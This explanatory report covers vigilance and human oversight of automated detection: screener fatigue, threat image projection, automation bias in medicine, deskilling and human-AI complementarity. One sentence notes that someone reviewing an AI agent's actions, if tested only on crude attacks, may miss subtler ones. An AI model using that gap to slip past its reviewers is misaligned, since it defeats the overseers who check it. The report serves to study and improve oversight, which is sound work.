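A change in the criterion can do a lot of harm even when skill stays the same. Suppose the detector from the earlier example, with a d′ of 2.49, is now a person who has become stricter after hours of seeing almost no signals. As before, 50 of 10,000 items are signals.

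| | c = 0.40 | c = 1.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 20% | 48% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 0.7% |
| Signals found, out of 50 | 40 | 26 |
| False alarms | 498 | 72 |

The stricter watcher misses 14 more signals but raises 426 fewer false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is less than about 30 times as bad as a false alarm. In theory, the optimal threshold rises as signals become rarer, so becoming stricter is roughly the right response. In Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware*, Wolfe compares this shift to foraging. An animal keeps looking for berries it knows are there, but if it never finds any, it does better to spend its time elsewhere.

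The same behaviour is unacceptable if a miss means a bomb on an aircraft. Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. The best criterion for this watcher is then about −0.65, at which the watcher would catch all but one or two of the 50 signals and raise more than 2,700 false alarms. Few people would keep this up unprompted, because each false alarm means a search, a delay and perhaps an annoyed passenger, while a screener can work for years without meeting a bomb. This daily experience pushes the watcher towards a higher criterion, which leads to more misses.

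The calculation also assumes that the watcher examines every item equally well, whatever the criterion, but people stop searching sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look directly at fewer of the objects in each picture. They cannot report a gun they never looked at, no matter how willing they are to raise an alarm.

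### Shorter watches

The obvious remedy for tired watchers is to relieve them sooner. As of 2023, European Union rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes before they take a break or change tasks. Naval sonar watches are much longer, typically two to three hours on helicopters and 8 to 12 hours on ships and submarines, according to Arrabito and colleagues.

The 20-minute limit probably comes from laboratory tests like Mackworth's, and Buser and colleagues examined whether it suits baggage screening. Their 71 screeners worked for an hour, either continuously or with a ten-minute break every 20 minutes. Discriminability did not fall in either group, and breaks made no difference to detection. However, screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress.

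The researchers then ran a four-month field study at an international airport, where 22 screeners could work for up to an hour and stop whenever they felt tired. The screeners analysed about 250,000 images in 1,170 sessions. Their hit rate on test images fell during a session only when they analysed many images per minute. They also sent fewer bags for a manual search as a session went on, which suggests that they became stricter about what counted as suspicious. An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez also found a decline only under a high workload. That decline was about 2 percentage points in sessions of up to 30 minutes.

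These results make a fixed 20-minute limit look stricter than necessary, and Buser suggests considering 30 to 40 minutes. The results don't justify compulsory hour-long sessions, because the screeners in the field study chose when to stop, after 35 minutes on average, and the longest sessions probably came from people who still felt alert. Baggage screening also differs from the clock test because every bag requires a decision. Performance may decline sooner when someone watches a quiet stream and acts only when something looks wrong.

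### Planting test signals

Airports also try to make threats less rare, so that screeners have something to find. A system called threat image projection adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-rays of about 1 to 4 per cent of real bags. The screener has to report it, and the system records whether they did, which gives the airport a continuous measure of screeners' hit rate.

Buser and colleagues checked that measure against covert tests, in which people try to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Their data from one airport covered 1.2 million projected threats and 1,194 covert tests over four years. Screeners who detected more projected threats were also more likely to pass a covert test, and overall they caught 79.5 per cent of the items. (Other checkpoints have done far worse: *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites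 a miss rate of 95 per cent for baggage screeners.)

The system therefore works outside the laboratory as a test of screeners. It is less certain that it makes them better at catching real threats, because the airport did not compare screeners who had projected threats with others who had none. Even with projected threats, prevalence is only a few per cent, and most of the studies in Caruso's meta-analysis found the low-prevalence effect at that level. Screeners may also learn to recognise the images in the library. The average hit rate on projected threats rose over the four years, and Buser recommends replacing some of the images regularly, perhaps 10 per cent a year. Another study found that about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic, so screeners might get better at detecting them without getting better at detecting real threats.

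Evidence from other fields is mixed. In a 1994 sonar experiment, Mackie, Wylie and Smith found that inserting artificial signals helped people detect targets on a visual display and respond to them sooner. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images.

Planted signals are likely to help most with the kinds of threat they imitate. If players of *Airport Scanner* missed the rarest items while finding plenty of common ones, a screener who regularly sees projected knives may still miss an unusual bomb. Similarly, someone who reviews an AI agent's actions and has been tested only with crude, obvious attacks may miss subtler ones.

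### Bursts of practice and a second reader

In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only one increased detection of rare targets: giving people short bursts of searching in which targets were common and each answer received immediate feedback. People kept their more lenient criterion for reporting a target when they went back to searching for rare targets without feedback.

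The bursts also increased false alarms, as a shift in criterion should. In the example above, a burst that moved the watcher's c from 1.20 back to 0.40 would recover 14 signals but add 426 false alarms. That trade-off may be well worth accepting at a checkpoint, but the evidence comes from experiments, and a burst takes screeners away from checking real bags.

The timing of feedback matters. Mackworth found that feedback helped people on a long watch, but Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item makes the low-prevalence effect larger. When almost nothing is a target, people nearly always learn that they were right to answer "absent". Some researchers have instead given false feedback that exaggerates how many targets people miss. This can make people more willing to answer "present", even in a mammogram-reading task, but an employer who relied on it would have to keep deceiving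 the staff.

A second watcher can improve discriminability as well as change the criterion, if the two work separately. Suppose two watchers, each with a c of 1.20, examine all 10,000 items, and an item is flagged if either reports it. If their errors are independent, they find about 38 of the 50 signals and raise about 144 false alarms. A single watcher who became lenient enough to raise 144 false alarms would find only 31 signals.

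Real readers' errors overlap, so the true gain will be smaller. Readers may also rely on each other, which could be why pairs working together on the same search did no better in Wolfe's experiment. If the second reader is a machine, the person may defer to it even when it is wrong.

### Machines and rare signals

A program does not get tired or bored. If its d′ is 2.49 in the first minute, it will still be 2.49 ten hours later on the same kind of data, and its threshold will stay where its developers set it. This consistency is an advantage over people in long watches for rare events.

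But a fixed threshold can be wrong for the prevalence where a program is used, as it was for the HIV tests. Suppose developers test a program on examples that are half signals, and choose the threshold that gives the most correct answers. With a d′ of 2.49, that threshold has a hit rate and a correct-rejection rate of about 89 per cent. On the stream with 50 signals in 10,000 items, the program then finds about 45 of the signals and raises about 1,060 false alarms. If the staff who handle the reports complain, the developers may raise the threshold to a c of 1.20, and the program will then miss 24 of the 50 signals, as many as the strict human watcher.

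Developers can run the program on the same recordings at several thresholds, count the misses and false alarms at each, and choose a threshold deliberately. A person's criterion drifts without anyone choosing it, and an employer can detect the drift only by testing the person with enough known signals.

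## What happens when a person checks a machine's answer

An alert watcher can look directly at a signal and still not report it because a machine classified it as harmless. The third premise of the argument for keeping a person in the loop is that people will follow their own judgement when the machine is wrong, but doctors in experiments did so only some of the time. They also overruled the machine when it was right, so urging them to be more sceptical would not solve the problem.

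### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where a computer controls the process and an operator steps in when something goes wrong. The argument has five steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator gets what is left, including watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
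2. Skills and knowledge fade without practice, and a machine that works well leaves the operator little to practise on.
3. The operator has to take over when something unusual is happening, which takes more skill than normal running.
4. Nobody can keep watching closely for failures that almost never come.
5. So the better the machine works, the less prepared the operator is for its failures.

Operators who controlled a process by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring the computer lacks that feel when the computer fails, and may have to act at once. Bainbridge also cited Mackworth's vigilance experiments as evidence that people can't stay attentive for long to a display where little happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when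 the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't keep them attentive either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer works faster and takes more into account than the operator can, the operator cannot follow its reasoning and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task".

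In many detection tasks, a person can reach an answer independently of the machine. A doctor, for example, can listen to the same heart sound as a program and make a separate judgement. The difficulty is knowing what to do when the two answers differ.

### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias means following an automatic system's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Complacency means checking the system too little because it usually works. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues connect automation bias with incorrect advice and complacency with missing advice. For example, a person reading a scan may show automation bias when a program marks healthy tissue as a tumour, and complacency when it fails to mark a real one. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review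 of earlier experiments, complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention.

In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley call relying too much on a machine "misuse" and making too little use of one that works "disuse". Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to stay through the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

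Disuse can do harm in medicine too. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasound examinations, half of which showed a severely narrowed aortic valve. An AI system flagged every severe case. The cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6 per cent of the severe cases without the system and only slightly fewer with it. Most of their errors were in cases where the pressure difference across the valve was misleadingly low. They went by their own judgement, as the third premise requires, and kept making these errors even after the system had given them the right diagnosis.

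### When giving way is the better bet

Suppose a doctor classifies 75 per cent of heart sounds correctly as normal or abnormal, a program classifies 90 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent. With only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree:

P(doctor right, program wrong) = 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.075

P(doctor wrong, program right) = 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225

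When a doctor and the program disagree, the program is right three times out of four. A doctor who can tell which of their own answers are reliable might still do better by overruling the program only in those cases. Otherwise, the best policy is to accept the program's answer every time, which makes the check useless.

The best policy changes if the program gets worse.

| Program's accuracy | Expected disagreements in 10 cases | Share of disagreements in which the doctor is right |
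|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 25% |
| 60% | 4.5 | 67% |
| 50% | 5 | 75% |
| 0% | 7.5 | 100% |

When the program's accuracy falls from 90 to 60 per cent, the doctor should switch from accepting its answer to keeping their own when the two disagree. But the only change the doctor sees is one or two more disagreements in every ten cases, which the doctor could easily attribute to harder recordings.

### A machine that got steadily worse

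In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians could cope with such a decline. Of their 48 participants, whom they call physicians, 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 heart sound recordings, half of them abnormal, with advice from an AI system. The researchers told them the system had been 96 per cent accurate in tests.

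The researchers had edited the advice so that it was right for 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, then 60, 50 and finally 0 per cent. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong. The researchers gave no feedback on which answers were right.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first set to 58 per cent in the last. Half of them also classified each recording before they saw the advice, and the accuracy of these first answers did not fall significantly, so the decline came from the bad advice.

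Because there were only two possible answers, these averages also show how often participants overruled the system. All of its advice in the last set was wrong, so participants overruled it in the 58 per cent of cases they got right and followed it in the other 42 per cent. In the first set, copying the advice every time would have scored 90 per cent. Participants averaged 81 per cent, so they must have overruled between about 10 and 20 per cent of the system's *correct* answers.

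Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, even though the system had been wrong ten times in a row by the end.

This was an artificial failure. A real one might develop more slowly or come and go, and a physician in a clinic would have other information about the patient, such as vital signs. Time pressure and competing tasks in a clinic could also make the failure harder to notice. The results are still strong evidence against relying on one person, without feedback, to discover that a machine has broken down.

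### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

One proposed remedy for over-reliance on AI is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means arranging a task so that people have to think it through. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that cognitive forcing could reduce over-reliance. A plausible reason is that someone who sees the advice first may look for evidence that fits it, while someone who has already examined the case can treat the advice as a second opinion.

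To test this remedy, 24 participants in the heart-sound study gave a first answer before seeing the advice. Schlicker and colleagues expected them to do better than the others, but in the last set they got 52 per cent of their answers right, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the advice first. The difference is little more than one recording per person, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but nothing in the study suggests that it helped.

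These participants formed their own judgements and then abandoned many of them. During the experiment, their confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the system, although their accuracy did not fall. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants doubted themselves rather than the machine.

The mistake was reasonable given what the researchers had told them. If a doctor who is right 75 per cent of the time disagrees with a program that is right 96 per cent of the time, the odds are eight to one that the program is right. Judging first makes each disagreement obvious, but someone who believes the 96 per cent figure will usually assume the error is their own. Judging first might work better if people also had an honest, up-to-date estimate of the machine's accuracy.

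Making a judgement before checking the machine's answer also takes time. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with computer assistance because they still made all the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer.

The first answers may be more useful to a hospital than to the doctor who gives them. In the example above, one doctor would see disagreements rise from 3 in 10 to 4 or 5, which could be chance. A hospital that pooled 1,000 first answers from many doctors would see disagreements rise from about 300 to about 450, which would be hard to miss. Schlicker and colleagues did not test such a scheme, but they argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect a malfunction.

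### Picking out the wrong answers from a useful machine

When a machine has an ordinary error rate, most of its advice is worth following, and the person checking it has to find the particular answers that are wrong. Slides hosted by NASA describe a trade-off in which a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when the system works and greater problems when it fails.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated how suspicious each of 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

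| Radiologists | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the middle column.

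Training in the weaknesses of AI does not remove the effect either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases after taking a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate the models' output. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors.

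Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 20). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the others.

Those averages combine cases with good and bad advice. If the two groups did equally well when the advice was correct, and the cases were similar in difficulty, the physicians got about 62 per cent of the diagnoses right when the advice was wrong. Errors in the advice therefore lowered accuracy substantially, but the physicians still usually reached the right diagnosis, in some cases perhaps because they had not consulted the advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

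A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce the harm from wrong advice. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests and, for each case, an estimate of the advice's accuracy, shown as a number and a red, amber or green light.

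This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw the advice alone (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14-point drop that flawed advice caused in the earlier trial. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different participants and models, and the later one had no group with error-free advice.

The coloured light was based on the average of three other language models, so some of the improvement may have come from following a second machine's warning about the first. Such warnings should work well for errors that researchers insert, since other models have no particular reason to share them. But if a misleading case causes a model's error, other models may make the same mistake. The light would then be green, and the physician would have to disagree with several machines instead of one.

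The share of wrong advice in these experiments was 30 to 50 per cent, more than most doctors would accept from a real product. *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* is more realistic because the AI systems made their own errors. Physicians used written scan reports to classify deposits in neck arteries. Junior physicians made their most common mistake 88 times without help and 21 times with the language model DeepSeek-R1. In 33 of their 800 readings (4.1 per cent), they were right without AI and wrong with it, mostly in borderline cases. The model probably prevented more errors than it caused.

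People also catch many machine errors in practice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent of the cases led to unnecessary drugs. Clinicians rejected the diagnosis in the other three quarters, which is consistent with the third premise.

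### Learning from what happens to patients

Doctors often find out how their patients fared, which could show them over time that a machine is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, which reports two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then learned immediately whether the patient had recovered.

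The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. In the second, 70 per cent recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 to 100.

| | Drug works equally for all | Drug is useless |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
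| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

Because the physicians tended to follow the labels, they left few of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated. In the second experiment, the average physician gave the drug to 23 or 24 of these 30 patients, and about 16 of those recovered. The other 6 or 7 went untreated, and 4 or 5 of them recovered. The recovery rates were about the same, but 16 recoveries after taking a drug are easy to remember, and so few untreated patients make a poor comparison group.

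People readily come to believe in a useless drug when most patients get better anyway, so the AI labels were probably not the main reason why the physicians did. Vinas and colleagues also had no group without labels for comparison. The gap of about 20 points between the two kinds of patient is better evidence of the labels' influence. Because the disease was invented, the physicians had no medical knowledge of it to weigh against the labels, so the experiments don't show that doctors would abandon a judgement based on expertise. But they do show how feedback can fail to expose a bad classifier when the classifier influences which cases people test. The same could happen in triage if analysts learn the truth only about the items that a machine sends them.

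### Loss of skill

Relying on a machine might also make people worse at working without it, as Bainbridge's second step predicts. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this at four Polish centres. Doctors there used a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. They switched it on or off depending on the date.

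The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors' hit rate cannot be calculated from the detection rate here, because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas. If 40 per cent of patients had them in both periods, the hit rate fell from 71 to 56 per cent. But if the share of patients with adenomas fell from 40 to about 32 per cent, the hit rate stayed the same. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline in the detection rate after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they could not rule out other differences because they did not assign patients at random to the earlier or later period.

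The centres also became much busier, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity for patients on their waiting lists. Doctors in a hurry might have spent less time looking, but the study had no data on how long each examination took. The detection rate fell by 15 percentage points among the five female doctors and by about 3 among the 14 men, though this difference could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

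A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

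| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the less experienced doctors' improvement while they had AI. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. The trial could have missed a small loss, and some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. They also had about two years of ordinary practice during the study, which might have hidden a decline. *Long-term computer-aided detection*, a study by Okumura and colleagues covering three years, likewise found that detection without AI held steady. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls that result reassuring.

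The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other colonoscopies when their unaided detection fell, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Polish doctors also worked without AI in nearly half of their examinations, so they had plenty of practice. If the decline was real, they had probably come to expect help and looked less carefully without it, rather than forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. This effect could fade after doctors stop using AI, but it would matter whenever the system failed without warning.

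Neither study included anyone who had learned the job with AI from the start. The Polish doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises the same concern about people who use AI agents for tasks they have not mastered. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. Someone who has never done the job unaided would have to acquire the skill through that practice.

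## When a person and a machine together beat either alone

A person who is alert, can see the signal and trusts their own judgement may still fail to improve on the machine's result. The argument for keeping a person in the loop therefore has a fourth premise, that the person adds more than they take away. A pair that meets this standard shows complementarity, meaning that it does better than either member alone. Many studies only test whether doctors do better with a program than without one. That is a lower standard, because a mediocre doctor could meet it just by copying a good program's answers.

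### How much a second detector can add

Suppose a person and a machine each score items by how much they look like a signal, with d′ values of d₁ and d₂. Scores vary even among items of the same kind, and ρ is the correlation between the person's variations and the machine's. If ρ is 0, an item that misleads the machine is no more likely than any other to mislead the person, but if ρ is close to 1, the same items mislead both.

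Someone can combine the two numbers, x₁ and x₂, in a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. On average, the sum is higher for signals than for noise by w₁d₁ + w₂d₂, and its standard deviation is √(w₁² + w₂² + 2ρw₁w₂). Dividing the first by the second gives the pair's d′. It is highest when w₁ is proportional to d₁ − ρd₂ and w₂ to d₂ − ρd₁, and then

d′² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

| Better detector's d′ | Weaker detector's d′ | ρ | Pair's d′ |
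|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a d′ of 2.0 means finding 64 per cent of the signals, and a d′ of 2.5 means finding 80 per cent. When ρ rises to 0.5, the pair finds 67 per cent, so most of that gain disappears.

In the last row, the weaker detector adds nothing. Its best weight, d₂ − ρd₁, is zero, because anything it contributes is already in the better detector's evidence. This happens whenever ρ equals d₂/d₁. A weaker partner is therefore useful only if it errs on different cases. (When ρ is higher than d₂/d₁, the best weight is negative. In theory the pair can then gain by subtracting the weaker detector's number, as a measure of the noise they share, but few people would treat a colleague's opinion that way.)

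The formula gives the best performance the pair can achieve, but bad weights can make the pair worse than the better detector alone. In the last row, weighting both numbers equally gives a d′ of 1.7. Someone who knew both d′ values but assumed that the errors were independent would weight the numbers two to one and reach 1.9. Both results are lower than the better detector's d′ alone.

The gain also depends on graded evidence. As in the earlier example, a doctor who is right 75 per cent of the time cannot improve on a program that is right 90 per cent of the time if each only answers yes or no. If both gave graded evidence and their errors were independent, a weighted sum of their evidence would be right about 93 per cent of the time. The extra right answers come from cases where the program's evidence is nearly balanced and the doctor is fairly sure.

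Many machines give only an alert or silence. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) concludes that the person should use two criteria, a lenient one after an alert and a strict one after silence. The right settings are hard to judge by feel because they depend on how good the person and the machine each are, where the machine's own threshold lies and how much their errors overlap.

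The hardest condition to meet may be that the person and the machine make different errors. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, argue that above some level of error correlation, no rule that uses only the two sides' answers and confidence can beat the better side. Their simple formula for that level is exact only when both sides are close to chance. The limit exists because two detectors that fail on the same items mostly disagree about items where both are guessing. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives its own conditions and finds that current models do not naturally meet them on a range of real-world forecasting tests. Prompts designed to make the models' errors differ from people's had little effect.

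### What people do with a second opinion

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments supplied 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviations.

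| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the stronger of the two did better alone than the pair did together. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system. The AI systems are also old now. The pattern in the last two rows is more informative because it suggests that combining the two becomes harder to justify as the machine improves.

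Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with two tasks from one study, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for both. When classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In over 95 per cent of the systems in the meta-analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

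Combining people's judgements with the AI's could also have added almost nothing on the hotel reviews. If half of the reviews were fake and neither the people nor the AI favoured one answer, the people had a d′ of about 0.25 and the AI about 1.2. Even with independent errors and perfect weights, the combination would have scored less than half a percentage point above the AI alone. People also had many chances to overrule the AI when it was right.

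Pairing skilled professionals with AI does not guarantee a gain either. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. Seeing the clinical history did improve it, so the radiologists could contribute useful information that the AI never received.

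The radiologists did not ignore the AI. Their estimates moved towards its predictions, and they did better when it was highly confident but worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues found that two errors best explained the results. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated the two as independent although both came largely from the same X-ray. The second error is the one that reduced d′ from 2.0 to 1.9 in the example above. (The reference standard was the pooled opinion of five experienced radiologists, so "accuracy" here means agreement with them.)

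*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) mathematically models people who overlook the overlap between a machine's information and their own, and so count the same evidence twice. In the model, a person and a machine together can beat either alone only if the machine becomes good enough to help before it becomes good enough to replace the person. Because of the double counting, the range of machines that can help narrows as the overlap grows.

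### Would people learn to do better?

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers in Vaccaro's meta-analysis and found that participants were told the right answer after each case in only 10 of them. A typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases.

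| Studies | Average effect against the better of the two (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations with feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

An explanation may be persuasive whether or not the answer is right, and feedback gives people a way to learn to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the evidence is tentative. None of the studies varied feedback alone, so those with feedback may have differed in other ways, and their estimates are compatible with no gain. Monitoring is also a poor setting for this kind of learning, because people who watch for rare events seldom find out what they missed.

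Berger and colleagues also point out that gains are well documented when a statistical rule combines independent human and machine judgements. People then don't have to work out how much weight to give each judgement. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) analyses a simple rule of this type, in which a person and a machine judge a case separately and a second person decides if they disagree.

Suppose that each doctor is right 75 per cent of the time, the program is right 90 per cent of the time, and all errors are independent. The first doctor and the program are both right in 67.5 per cent of cases. They disagree in 30 per cent, where the second doctor decides and is right three quarters of the time. This brings the total to 90 per cent, the same as the program alone. If the doctors are right 80 per cent of the time, the total is about 93 per cent. The rule therefore helps when the doctors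 are nearly as accurate as the program, and it helps less when they and the program tend to make the same errors.

### Letting a score decide how many people read a scan

Breast screening studies have tested combinations of people and AI on hundreds of thousands of women. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review, distinguishes three ways to add AI: as an independent second reader, as triage, or as marks that radiologists see while they read.

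The largest randomised test is MASAI, a Swedish trial that used both triage and marks. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its main result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. About 90 per cent of scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

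The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, before the next round or within two years of the last one. They include cancers the readers missed and fast-growing ones that appeared later.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
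| Correct-rejection rate (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that, with AI support, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent and screening found 29 per cent more cancers. The hit rate rose without extra false alarms, so the readers had not just become more willing to flag scans. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished cancers from normal scans, rose from about 2.8 to about 3.0.

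MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is not much worse than the old one. The researchers decided in advance that the interval-cancer rate with AI-supported reading must not be more than 20 per cent higher. The observed ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading passed because the upper limit was below 1.20. The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, since the confidence interval includes 1 and a difference this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

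Choosing a margin of 20 per cent is also a judgement about what a health service should accept. At the standard group's rate, that margin would allow up to about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. People who think saving 44 per cent of the reading is worth that risk can rely on the result, while others would want a narrower margin and a bigger trial.

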